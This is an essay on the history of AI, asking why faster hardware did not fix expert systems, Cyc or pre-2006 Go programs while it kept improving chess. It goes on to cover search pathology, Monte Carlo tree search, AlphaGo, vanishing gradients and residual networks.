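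Adding the missing case takes two new rules and a change to an old one. Suppose the expert supplies a fourth rule: if the engine does not turn, the headlights are dim and the battery is new, then the cable is corroded. This rule has the most conditions, so it fires first. But rule 1 still fires afterwards and adds the conclusion that the battery is flat, so the program advises charging it. The author has to restrict rule 1 to old batteries and write a fifth rule that advises cleaning the cable. In a program with hundreds of rules, the author first has to find the ones that conflict.

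This explains why a collection of rules becomes hard to maintain as it grows, even when there is computing power to spare. It does not show that a large enough collection would fail. Somebody might have overcome brittleness by writing down most of what people know about everyday life, rather than just car repair or medicine.

### Cyc: forty years of writing knowledge by hand

Douglas Lenat tried to do this with the Cyc project, which he began in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium American companies had formed in response to the Fifth Generation project. He later continued it at his own company, Cycorp. His staff wrote down facts so obvious that reference books leave them out, for example that people stop buying things when they die. A specialised program that ran out of rules could then fall back on this general knowledge. Lenat also expected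 Cyc to eventually know enough to read ordinary text and learn most of the rest for itself.

Over four decades, Cyc grew to between 25 and 30 million rules and assertions. By outside estimates, this took about 2,000 person-years and cost about $200 million, or roughly $7 per assertion. For comparison, the largest expert system in the Carnegie Mellon measurements had about 1,100 rules. Cyc found some commercial and government customers, but it never became able to learn mostly by reading instead of relying on people to write its knowledge by hand.

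Cyc is the best available test of whether expert systems simply needed more rules, and the result counts against that idea. Cyc had thousands of times as many entries as a typical expert system but did not acquire general competence. The test is imperfect because Cycorp published few results on standard benchmarks, so outsiders cannot plot Cyc's ability against its size. A defender could also argue that the threshold for general competence is 100 million assertions, since nobody has funded a test at that scale.

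Cyc also complicates the claim that speed did not matter. General-purpose reasoning over its millions of assertions was often too slow, because the number of possible chains of inference grows much faster than the number of assertions. So its developers wrote many specialised reasoning procedures, each fast on one kind of question. A program with far more knowledge may therefore be limited by compute again. The Carnegie Mellon finding that a program's size hardly affects its speed holds for programs whose developers divided the work into small pieces, and common-sense knowledge is hard to divide that way.

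### Competing explanations

Tick (1992) noted in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign researchers saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the Fifth Generation's main failure. Haridi and Sundstrom wrote that computing had been moving from specialised to general-purpose machines since 1985, and that ICOT had not been flexible enough to follow. The underlying problem, as Bibel described it, is that ordinary machines may have improved enough to cancel a special machine's advantage by the time it is ready. Lisp machines, American computers with special circuits for running Lisp, faced the same competition from ordinary computers.

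This explains well why few people used ICOT's machines, but it does not explain the missing abilities. The same rules would have reached the same conclusions on a cheaper computer. Better hardware choices would have let more people write applications, which might have helped indirectly, but they would still have had to get the knowledge from experts.

Commercial failure is also weak evidence about capability. According to a June 1992 New York Times story, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the project had failed to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Yet Japanese companies were adopting expert systems at the time. Edward Feigenbaum, who led an American panel that studied them, said there did not "seem to be a lot of barriers" to their introduction, the Stanford University News Service reported. An impressive machine can fail to find buyers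 while a program that is useful for one narrow task sells well without becoming any more general.

A shortage of knowledge fits the evidence better. It explains why expert systems did well inside their fields and badly outside them, and why faster machines changed neither. But after Cyc, it seems unlikely that entering more knowledge by hand would have solved the problem. Some knowledge also can't be collected through interviews. *Learning Linear Causal Models* points out that for many tasks there are no human experts to ask.

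The remaining explanation is that expert systems did not learn. A rule-based program uses compute only to apply knowledge that somebody has already written down, whereas a program that learns can use compute to extract knowledge from data, so faster machines can ease the knowledge shortage. The 1981 plan asked for learning, and ICOT did some research on deriving general rules from examples, but its main products were machines, a language and an operating system for running programs that people had written.

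Learning is the most plausible candidate for what the faster machines lacked, since the systems that now converse in everyday language acquired that ability mostly from data. But those systems came about three decades after the Fifth Generation machines and used vastly more text and training compute than anyone had in 1992, so their success does not show that a learning algorithm alone would have given ICOT's machines the abilities it had planned.

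## Why did faster machines improve chess programs but not Go programs?

Chess and Go are both two-player board games with no hidden information or chance, and programmers had the same increasingly fast processors for both. More run-time compute kept making chess programs stronger, but it did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. The bigger obstacle was that Go programs had no good evaluation function to score the positions at which a search stops. Go also has many more legal moves, which is the usual explanation, but this mattered less.

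### Minimax and alpha-beta search

A game program looks ahead by building a tree of its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies to each, and so on to a set depth. A move by either player is one ply. The program scores the positions at the end of the tree and works backwards, assuming the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Claude Shannon outlined this method, minimax search, for chess in 1949.

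Suppose the program can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The evaluation function gives these scores, in pawns, from the program's point of view:

| Program's move | Score after the first reply | Score after the second reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 8 |

The opponent would choose the first reply to either move, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 1. The program therefore plays A, even though the highest score in the table comes after B.

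Alpha-beta search reaches the same decision with less work. Once the program knows that A is worth 3, it looks at the first reply to B and finds a score of 1. B can't be worth more than 1, whatever the other reply leads to, so the program skips that reply and scores three positions instead of four. If it had started with B, it would have had to score all four, because after a first score of 3 for A, the second reply could still make A worse than B.

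The saving therefore depends on looking at good moves first. According to *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999), a program that orders its moves nearly perfectly can search about twice as deep with alpha-beta as with plain minimax. Alpha-beta saves nothing over minimax if the program looks at moves in the worst possible order.

A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, and a Go position about 250, the figure in *Strategic Evaluation in Complex Domains* (1997). Each further ply multiplies the work by that number under minimax, and by roughly its square root under well-ordered alpha-beta. A machine a thousand times faster then buys this much extra depth in the same time:

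| | Chess (35 moves) | Go (250 moves) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 1.9 plies | 1.3 plies |
| Alpha-beta, best order | 3.9 plies | 2.5 plies |

Go programs get about two thirds of the extra depth that chess programs get, but that handicap does not explain why they gained almost nothing. On a 9 by 9 board, Go starts with 82 legal moves, counting a pass, and has around 30 late in the game, according to *Monte Carlo Go Has a Way to Go*, by Yoshimoto, Yoshizoe and colleagues. With 55 moves, about the middle of that range, a thousandfold speed-up adds 3.4 plies, nearly as many as in chess. Yet researchers chose the small board because it kept many of the difficulties of the full game.

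### What extra depth bought in chess

To measure the value of depth, a researcher can play a program against a copy of itself that searches one ply deeper. Ken Thompson did this with Belle, a chess machine he had helped to build at Bell Laboratories, and published the results in 1982. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, describes 100 games, played in matches of 20, at depths from three to eight plies. Each extra ply added an average of 246 rating points, a lead that means scoring about 80% of the available game points. The gain did not shrink as the search got deeper. A second experiment, with 300 games at four to nine plies, gave 217 rating points per ply and a slight hint of diminishing returns.

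Twenty games are too few to detect a gradual decline. If one copy scores 75% over 20 games, the 95% range for its true scoring rate is 56% to 94%. Heinz estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games and concluded that none of the earlier experiments had measured the gains reliably. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (1997), Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues had noted that extra depth clearly helped less and less in Othello and checkers, while chess programs still scored roughly 80% with each added ply.

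Heinz settled the question in 2001 with the commercial program Fritz 6, playing 3,000 games per match. Haworth, in *Self-Play*, tabulates the results:

| Depths in plies | Rating gain | Won by the deeper copy | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 159 | 56.2% | 30.5% |
| 7 against 6 | 169 | 54.8% | 35.5% |
| 8 against 7 | 137 | 48.6% | 40.4% |
| 9 against 8 | 134 | 47.8% | 41.2% |
| 10 against 9 | 115 | 41.7% | 48.4% |
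| 11 against 10 | 92 | 37.5% | 50.8% |
| 12 against 11 | 84 | 35.3% | 53.1% |

The gain fell by half but stayed well above zero, so returns in chess diminished but did not stall. Hsu estimated that searching four plies deeper requires examining up to a thousand times as many positions, or about two and a half doublings of speed per ply. At that rate, each doubling was worth 68 points at seven plies and 34 at twelve. Part of the decline may come from chess itself, because good players draw more often. The deeper copy lost about as many games at twelve plies as at six, but it won fewer and drew more. Guid and Bratko (2007) analysed more than 40,000 positions from grandmasters' games and found that the pattern of diminishing returns also depended partly on the quality of the program's evaluation function.

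Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, originally wanted to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. Deep Blue, with 480 chess chips (not the 256 that Moravec gave), came close, at 700 times Belle's speed. Belle examined about 180,000 positions a second, according to *a short history of computer chess*. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports an average of 126 million a second for the machine's longer searches during the 1997 match against Garry Kasparov. In three minutes it could search every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies, compared with eight or nine for Belle. This is close to what the arithmetic for alpha-beta predicts, but partly by luck, because Deep Blue gave up about two plies of uniform depth to follow forcing sequences further, sometimes to 40 plies.

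Speed alone had not been enough to beat Kasparov. An earlier version of Deep Blue was level with him after four games in 1996 and then lost the last two. Hsu thought that Kasparov had found gaps in the machine's knowledge of chess. For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips and redesigned the evaluation function, increasing the number of position features from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Campbell and colleagues judged that the search was already good enough and spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation function. More work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster, but the team used that time to add chess knowledge. Six games cannot show how much each change contributed to the victory, but the team with the fastest chess machine in the world had decided that it needed better evaluation more than it needed more speed.

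Chess programmers could also make their evaluation more reliable with relatively little extra computation. If a search stops just after a queen captures a pawn, the program may count a pawn gained even though the opponent can take the queen. Chess programs therefore keep searching through captures until the exchanges end, and only then score the position. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with this addition matched one without it that searched four plies deeper. The addition requires searching two to four times as many positions, while four more plies require up to a thousand times as many, so its compute-equivalent gain was at best several hundredfold.

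### The record in Go

Go players hold kyu grades, which count down to 1 as they improve, and then dan grades, which count up from 1. When players differ in strength, the weaker one starts with extra stones on the board, roughly one for each grade of difference. This handicap makes it possible to compare a weak program with a strong human.

computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* collects publicised games on the full board of 19 by 19 lines between leading programs and people of known rank. It concludes that faster processors had little effect from about 2000 to 2006. British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* adds further games. With computer-go.info's conversion rules, some of the results work out as follows:

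| Year | Program | Result | Implied strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Handtalk | Won two of three games against trainee professionals, with 11 stones | About 6 kyu |
| 2003 | Go++ | Beat a 5-kyu amateur with 9 stones | At least about 14 kyu |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Beat a 4-dan professional with 8 stones | About 1 kyu |
| 2008 | MoGo | Beat an 8-dan professional with 9 stones | About 1 kyu |
| 2012 | Zen | Beat a 9-dan professional with 4 stones | 5 to 6 dan |

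We can learn little from the 2003 game, because a much weaker program could have won it. The Ing Foundation's prizes are better evidence for the early part of the stall. From 1987 the foundation, based in Taiwan, offered money to programs that could beat trainee professionals, with larger sums for smaller handicaps and more than $1 million for a win on equal terms. When it stopped its sponsorship after the 2001 tournament, programs had won only the prizes for handicaps of 11 stones or more, and Handtalk had already won at 11 stones in 1997.

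This record is much thinner than the one for chess. Each result rests on a few games, the ranks come from different national systems, and the programs ran on very different hardware. People who knew a program's weaknesses could also beat it at very large handicaps. In 1998 very strong players still won after giving 25 to 30 stones. The stall was not complete either. The British Go Association says that programs were still improving in 2006, only more slowly.

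The increase in compute was also modest. If processor speed doubled every two years, it grew eightfold between 2000 and 2006. With perfectly ordered alpha-beta, that adds about 1.2 plies of search depth in chess and three quarters of a ply in Go. By the Fritz figures, an eightfold speed-up would have raised a chess program's rating by roughly 100 to 200 points, and a handful of handicap games could easily miss a gain of that size. Matches between fast and slow copies of the same Go program would be stronger evidence, but these records contain none. The case for a stall therefore also depends on reports from people in the field. The British Go Association wrote that the algorithms in the best programs "did not scale well, if at all".

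### Why a Go position is hard to score

In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a usable first estimate of who is ahead, because a queen is worth more than a pawn almost everywhere on the board. In Go, all stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether the opponent will eventually capture it. Scoring a position therefore means judging which stones will survive a long game, as Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto, who worked on the problem, explain in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*

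The rules of capture make such judgements fragile. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called "eyes", is permanently safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Suppose a group of 15 stones has one eye and might make another. Its owner keeps 15 points if it lives and the opponent gets them if it dies, so the score changes by 30 points, and players often win by much less. A single move may decide whether the group lives, and a program may have to search through a long fight to find that move. Chess programs could wait for a short run of captures to end before scoring a position, but Go has no comparably quick test for whether a position has settled.

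Müller writes in *Counting the Score* that many early Go programs never computed a score for the whole board. They relied on hand-written rules that proposed moves for particular local goals. A faster processor can do little for such a program, because applying the rules already takes almost no time. Bouzy and Helmstetter (2004) wrote that search over the whole board was not possible in Go, and that programs that relied on knowledge were very hard to improve. Builders of expert systems had much the same difficulty improving their programs.

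### How deeper search can make decisions worse

With a poor evaluation function, one would expect extra depth to help less. In some games it does active harm. Nau, in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved this in 1980 for an infinite family of trees. Whenever a choice matters in one of these trees, exactly m of the moves are right and n are wrong. The evaluation function makes random errors that are independent from one position to the next. For almost every pattern of errors, and for all but finitely many values of m and n, the theorem is that

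probability of a correct decision → m/(m + n) as the search depth grows.

As the search gets deeper, all the moves become increasingly likely to receive the same score. The program then has no basis for choosing between them, so its chance of being right approaches that of picking a move at random. This holds as long as the search does not reach the end of the game, where the true outcome is known.

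A small example shows where the errors come from. Suppose every position has two moves, and call a position won if the player to move can force a win. A position is lost if both moves lead to positions the opponent can win, and won otherwise. If the outcomes are independent and the share of won positions, w, is the same at every level, then the share of lost positions is w². So w = 1 − w², which gives w of about 0.618.

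Now suppose the evaluation function misjudges 1% of the positions at the bottom of the tree. Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, work out the error one level up for each kind of position:

- In a lost position, both moves are bad. The program thinks it is winning if it misjudges either of them, which happens 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of the time.
- In a won position with one good move, the program goes wrong only if it misjudges the good move and judges the bad one correctly, which happens 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99% of the time.
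- In a won position with two good moves, it has to misjudge both, which happens 0.01% of the time.

With w = 0.618, about 76.4% of won positions have one good move and the rest have two. One level of search therefore roughly doubles the error in lost positions and multiplies the error in won positions by about 0.764. One level further up, the two swap places, because the moves from a lost position lead to won ones and the errors in won positions come mostly from lost ones. Over two levels the error in either kind of position grows by a factor of about 2 × 0.764 = 1.53:

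| Depth of search | Positions scored | Error at the top |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 2.3% |
| 6 | 64 | 3.4% |
| 8 | 256 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.5% |

Multiplying 1% by 1.53 five times gives 8.3%, though the exact figure is a little lower because errors sometimes cancel. In this game, a program that does a thousand times more work judges its position much less reliably than one that does not search.

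Because the assumptions may seem too artificial to matter, Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, tested a playable game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented for other purposes. Players start with a board of randomly placed ones and zeros and take turns cutting it in half and discarding one half, until the last remaining square determines the winner. A natural evaluation function counts the ones. With 15 moves left, a program that used this function and looked one ply ahead chose correctly 58.8% of the time when the choice mattered. Looking 13 plies ahead, it chose correctly 50.1% of the time, no better than chance. This happened even though counting ones becomes much more accurate near the end of the game, where the deeper searches applied it.

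Nau then kept the moves and the evaluation function the same and changed only how the board was filled. Each possible move now raised or lowered a position's strength by one, and the total determined the values of the final squares. Positions close together in the tree therefore had similar strengths. In 3,200 simulated games with 14 moves left, the share of correct decisions rose from 87.7% with a one-ply search to 98.1% with a 12-ply search.

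Chess resembles this second version. One move seldom changes much, so a player who is a rook ahead is still ahead in most of the positions that follow. A deep search then compares a region of mostly good positions with a region of mostly bad ones, and a few mistakes in evaluating positions don't change which region looks better.

Other researchers emphasise different factors. Luštrek, in *Pathology in heuristic search*, showed that the harm from deeper search can disappear even when neighbouring positions are not similar, if positions have a range of values instead of just "won" and "lost". Positions deep in the tree are then more often clearly won or clearly lost, so the program confuses the two less often. According to Wilson and colleagues, Pearl argued that neighbouring positions in real games are not similar enough to explain why the harm disappears. He pointed to traps, which are moves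 that end the game early and so give the search some exact results. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, summarise a later analysis by Nau and colleagues, which found that deeper search does most harm when there are many moves, nearby positions differ a lot, and the evaluation function can return only a few different values.

Go has many possible moves, and the life or death of one group can change the score abruptly, so Go seems more vulnerable than chess to deeper search making play worse. But none of these studies measured whether this happened in a Go program. The theory explains why a program needs a suitable evaluation function to benefit from deeper search, but it does not establish that this mechanism caused the stall in Go.

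### Random games in place of judgement

A program can score a Go position without judging it directly, because the score is easy to count once a game is over. The program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. If random games end in a win 73% of the time after one move and 54% after another, it ranks the first move higher. The only rule the program needs beyond the rules of Go is not to fill in its own eyes, because doing so would destroy its safe groups.

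Brügmann tried a version of this idea in *Monte Carlo Go* (1993). The program reached about 25 kyu, a beginner's level, on the small board with no knowledge beyond the rules. Bruno Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter returned to the idea ten years later. Bouzy's program Olga, which used mostly random games, did better on the small board than his earlier program Indigo, which combined search with a lot of hand-written knowledge. Random games also gave Go programs an obvious use for faster hardware, because a faster machine can play more of them.

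In 2006, Yoshimoto and colleagues tested how much a Go program improved as it played more random games to choose each move. Earlier work had settled on about 10,000 random games per move as a practical compromise. They used up to 128 processors to play as many as 2.56 million. For a basic version of their program and two improved ones, they ran a series of 200-game matches between two copies of the same version, one of which played four times as many random games per move as the other. The first improved version made capturing moves more likely in the random games, and the second also stopped playing random games for moves that already looked inferior.

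In all three versions, the benefit of a fourfold increase shrank as the numbers grew. In the improved versions, it fell to a winning rate of around 55%. With only 200 games, the 95% range runs from 48% to 62%, so the last increase may not have helped. Even if the 55% is exact, it equals about 35 rating points for two doublings of compute, or 17 per doubling, half of what Fritz gained at twelve plies.

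By contrast, the better algorithm, which favoured captures, kept beating the basic one by about the same margin, however many random games both played. Yoshimoto and colleagues concluded that better hardware could not keep improving this kind of program, and recommended more work on improving the algorithms.

Adding random games should eventually stop improving the program, because it judges moves by their average result over random play. A move that sets a trap with a single correct answer looks excellent, because a random opponent rarely finds that answer. Quadrupling the number of games halves the sampling error, so going from 10,000 to 2.56 million makes the averages sixteen times more precise, but it does not correct this bias. The researchers' other test could not detect this kind of error, because it compared the program's choices with those of the same program after 64 million random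 games. It showed how quickly the choices settled down, not whether they were good.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The remedy came in the same year. Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone combined random games with a search tree and won a computer Go tournament on the KGS server in 2006. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT, which became the most widely used form of the new method, Monte Carlo tree search. The program repeats four steps:

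1. Starting from the current position, it moves down the tree by choosing promising moves for both players, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. From there it plays a random game to the end.
3. It adds the result to the record of every position it passed through on the way down.
4. It adds one new position to the tree.

In UCT, the program chooses the move with the highest value of

average result + c·√(ln N / n)

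where N is the number of times it has visited the current position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose it has tried one move 80 times with 60% wins and another 20 times with 45% wins. With c = 1, the first gets 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and the second 0.45 + 0.48 = 0.93. The program tries the second move next, because it knows so little about it. If that move goes on winning about 45% of the time, the first overtakes it after eleven more games.

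The program applies the same rule to the opponent's moves. When the opponent has one good answer to a trap, the games that include that answer turn out badly for the program. The search then chooses that answer more often for the opponent, and the trap's average score falls. More computing power therefore corrects the error, whereas playing more plain random games only measured it more precisely. The search also looks further ahead along promising lines than along others, which reduces the problem of having 250 legal moves.

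Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT finds the best move if given unlimited time, but later work found that in the worst case the time needed can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. Nguyen and Ramanujan also constructed games in which UCT, like minimax, makes worse decisions as it searches more. In one case they proved that this can happen even when UCT evaluates positions perfectly, if it explores too widely. Programmers learned that extra compute helps in Go from experience rather than from the proof.

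The best programs improved quickly, from about 6 kyu in the late 1990s to about 1 kyu in 2008 and 5 or 6 dan in 2012, by the conversion used above. According to computer-go.info, processor power became useful again when UCT was introduced, which is also easy to run on many processors at once. Better hardware alone can't explain the jump. MoGo used a supercomputer with 800 nodes for its 2008 win, but in the same year Crazy Stone got a result about as good on a personal computer with eight cores. On the small board, the program Fuego beat the professional Chou Chun-hsun without a handicap in 2009.

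Brügmann had described using random games to evaluate positions 13 years before UCT, but machines then could play few of them. Once machines were fast enough to play many, programs that relied on plain random games still stopped improving beyond a certain point. Go programs made large gains only when they combined a usable way to score positions with a search suited to it.

### Learned evaluation

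By 2014 progress had slowed again, as Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto acknowledged in IEEE Spectrum. They still expected that refining the method with a little more knowledge would eventually produce programs as good as the best humans. In October 2015 the German amateur champion Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6 dan, beat Zen by three games to one without a handicap. He had also beaten Crazy Stone in a match the year before.

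Programmers began using deep neural networks for Go in late 2014. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo combined two kinds of network with Monte Carlo tree search. One kind proposed plausible moves, so the search could ignore most of the roughly 250 legal ones. The other estimated the probability of winning from a position, and the program used this estimate as its evaluation function. Nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function for Go by hand, but a network could learn one from examples. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. In 2017 it won 60 fast games in a row against top professionals online, then beat Ke Jie, the world's best player, 3–0.

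These matches are weaker evidence about the missing part than the results of 2006 to 2008, because hardware and funding increased at the same time. According to computer-go.info, AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui, whereas programs at an event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two cores. Large companies had also begun to fund the work. The match results alone can't show how Zen would have played on AlphaGo's hardware.

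Alsakka (2026) tested the effect of search in chess by varying the amount of Monte Carlo tree search used with a small, fixed neural network of 3.45 million parameters. Without search, the network played at a rating of 2448. With 800 simulations per move it reached 2734, and each further doubling added about 55 points, up to 2967 at 12,800 simulations, with no sign of levelling off. With a good learned evaluation function, then, more run-time compute kept improving play over a range in which Yoshimoto and colleagues had found diminishing returns from extra random games, although the two experiments used different games.

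AlphaGo's successor also changed where the evaluation function came from. The original AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started with only the rules, played against itself, and surpassed the original within 40 days, according to the British Go Association. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that programming a computer to play reasonable Go would require either formalising the principles of good strategy or designing a program that learns. Forty years of attempts to formalise strategy had produced programs that barely improved on faster machines. Programs that learn could use computing power during training to produce the evaluation function that those earlier programs had lacked during play.

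## What held back neural networks before 2012?

The networks that learned to evaluate Go positions relied on backpropagation, a training method popular since 1986. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories used it to train a network that read handwritten postal codes, and by the late 1990s their systems read 10% to 20% of bank cheques in the United States. But networks did badly on larger and more complex images, and in the mid-1990s most researchers turned to other methods. They returned to neural networks after 2012, when a network called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin in a contest to recognise objects in photographs.

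LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, blamed the slump in neural networks on slow computers, a lack of large labelled datasets, and software that researchers had to write from scratch and seldom shared. He credited the recovery to improvements in all three and to better methods. Later experiments help to separate these causes, and their results differ between images of digits and photographs.

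### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed function. Backpropagation compares the network's output with the correct answer, then works backwards from the last layer to calculate how much a small change in each weight would reduce the error.

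For example, a chain might have one input, one middle unit and one output, with weights of 0.5 and 2 and no fixed function. An input of 1 gives a middle value of 0.5 and an output of 1. If the correct answer is 2 and the error is the square of the difference, the error is 1.

1. Raising the output slightly reduces the error at a rate of 2.
2. The output is the second weight times 0.5, so raising the second weight reduces the error at a rate of 2 × 0.5 = 1.
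3. The output is also twice the middle value, so raising the middle value reduces the error at a rate of 2 × 2 = 4. Since the input is 1, the rate for the first weight is 4 as well.

If each weight rises by a tenth of its rate, the weights become 0.9 and 2.1. The output is then 1.89, and the error falls from 1 to about 0.01. Training a real network repeats this adjustment for thousands or millions of weights over many examples.

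A network with enough weights can also overfit, which means it fits the accidents of its training examples, such as a smudge on one particular 7, and then does badly on new images. Longer training does not fix this, but more examples or fewer weights can help. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues chose fewer weights for the 1989 digit reader they described in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. Their network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small detectors at every position in the image instead of learning separate weights for each position. It had fewer than 10,000 weights, partly because they had only 7,291 training images, a limit that a faster computer would not have removed.

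### Running the 1989 digit reader again

In 2022 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy rebuilt this network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than the three days it had taken on a Sun workstation in 1989. Karpathy believed the original images were lost, so he simulated them by shrinking the same number of digits from MNIST, a later collection. His copy misclassified 82 of 2,007 test digits, or 4.09%, compared with 5% for the original.

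He then added newer techniques one at a time, and separately tried more data:

| Version | Error on training images | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 method | 0.62% | 4.09% |
| New loss function | 0.00% | 4.38% |
| New optimiser as well | 0.00% | 3.59% |
| Shifted copies of the images as well | 1.70% | 2.19% |
| Dropout and simpler units as well | 1.47% | 1.59% |
| 1989 method with seven times more data | 2.03% | 2.74% |
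| All the new techniques with seven times more data | 1.07% | 1.25% |

The loss function is the training objective, and the optimiser is the rule that turns the calculated rates into changes in the weights. After Karpathy replaced both, the network made no mistakes on its training images but still misread 72 test digits, a clear case of overfitting. The largest gains came from two remedies. Karpathy shifted the training images by up to one pixel, a simple form of data augmentation, and used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them.

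Training the 1989 version for longer did not substantially improve it. The new techniques cut the errors from 82 to 32 and needed less than four times the training compute, so the final version would have taken almost 12 days on the old workstation. For this small network, better methods and more data reduced errors far more than a faster machine would have. Their benefits partly overlapped, since the extra data removed a third of the errors under the old method and about a fifth under the new one. The second gain is only seven or eight fewer misclassified digits, though, and could be chance.

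But Karpathy already knew which techniques had worked, while researchers in 1989 would have had to discover them. A laptop that trains the network in 90 seconds can run 960 trials in a day, which would have taken the Sun workstation almost eight years. Karpathy also kept the network about the same size throughout, and concluded that further progress would eventually have required a larger network and a bigger computer.

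The simulated images probably also make the new techniques look more effective than they are. The original data may not be lost, because Stanford University distributes a set of postal digits from AT&T, which owned Bell Laboratories, with the same numbers of training and test images. Stanford calls the test set "notoriously 'difficult'" and an error rate of 2.5% excellent. Two people who tried it also averaged 2.5%. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues report in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that a program damaged about 2% of the test digits when it cut them out of the postal codes. Karpathy's 1.25% error rate is therefore probably unachievable on the real test set.

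By the mid-1990s the same researchers felt "starved for training data" themselves, and they assembled MNIST, with 60,000 training images. A network called LeNet 1, with about 3,000 weights, took three days to train and had a 1.7% error rate on MNIST. It was too small to make good use of so many images. LeNet 5, with 60,000 weights and distorted copies of the training images, took 20 days and had a 0.9% error rate. LeCun and colleagues wrote that nobody had considered such a network five years earlier because it would have needed several months of training and more data than they had. The larger dataset made a larger network worthwhile, and that network needed more compute.

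### Vanishing gradients

More layers let a network represent more complicated functions, but they also make it harder to train. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal at every layer by a weight and by the slope of the unit's fixed function. Many early networks used an S-shaped function, the logistic sigmoid, whose slope is never more than 0.25. In a chain of such units with weights of 1, at most a quarter of the signal survives each layer:

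| Layers passed on the way back | Largest possible signal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.00098 |
| 10 | 0.00000095 |

The weights near the input therefore hardly change. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem, known as the vanishing gradient, in his 1991 diploma thesis, and Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published a similar analysis in 1994. *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) credits the 1994 paper with also describing the opposite problem, in which the signal explodes.

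The obvious remedies for the shrinking training signal do not work. Hochreiter's *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* shows that the signal shrinks along any path where the weights are below 4. Much larger weights push units onto the flat ends of the S-curve, where the slope is close to zero. A higher learning rate enlarges every weight change by the same factor, so the ratio between layers stays the same. Faster machines also help little. If each additional layer makes training take four times as long, a machine a thousand times faster can train only about five more layers in the same time.

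The training signal shrinks most in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, because they reuse the same weights at every step, so 100 steps act like 100 layers. In one of Hochreiter's tests, a network had to remember the first symbol of a sequence and reproduce it 100 steps later. Ordinary backpropagation had not learned this after 5 million sequences. Long short-term memory (LSTM), a design with units that carry the signal back without shrinking it, learned it after 5,040. The networks had almost the same number of weights, so on this task the better design was worth at least about 1,000 times more training compute. But the task was artificial, and Hochreiter notes that guessing the weights at random worked well on some simple problems of this kind.

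Part of the solution for networks that recognise images was a simpler unit, the rectified linear unit. It passes positive totals on unchanged, so its slope for positive totals is 1. LeCun credits these units and dropout with making it possible to train networks of about a dozen layers by backpropagation alone.

### Residual connections

Still deeper networks ran into another difficulty. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained networks with 18 and 34 layers on photographs in 1,000 categories and measured how often the first guess was wrong:

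| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| With residual connections | 27.88% | 25.03% |

The plain 34-layer network used twice as many operations per image as the 18-layer one and did slightly worse. Its error was also higher on the training images, which rules out overfitting as the cause. This is surprising because the deeper network could in principle have copied the shallower one and used its extra layers to pass the numbers on unchanged. Weights at least as good as the shallower network's therefore existed, but training did not find them, even when Kaiming He and colleagues ran it three times as long. They thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely explanation, because they had rescaled the numbers between layers and the signals did not shrink toward zero, but they did not identify the cause.

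Their remedy was a shortcut around every pair of layers, which adds the pair's input x to its output F(x):

output = F(x) + x

The two layers, with a shortcut around them, only have to produce zero to pass x on unchanged. The shortcuts added no weights and almost no computation, so they are the only important difference between the two 34-layer networks. The comparison is therefore very clear evidence that the missing piece was an algorithm.

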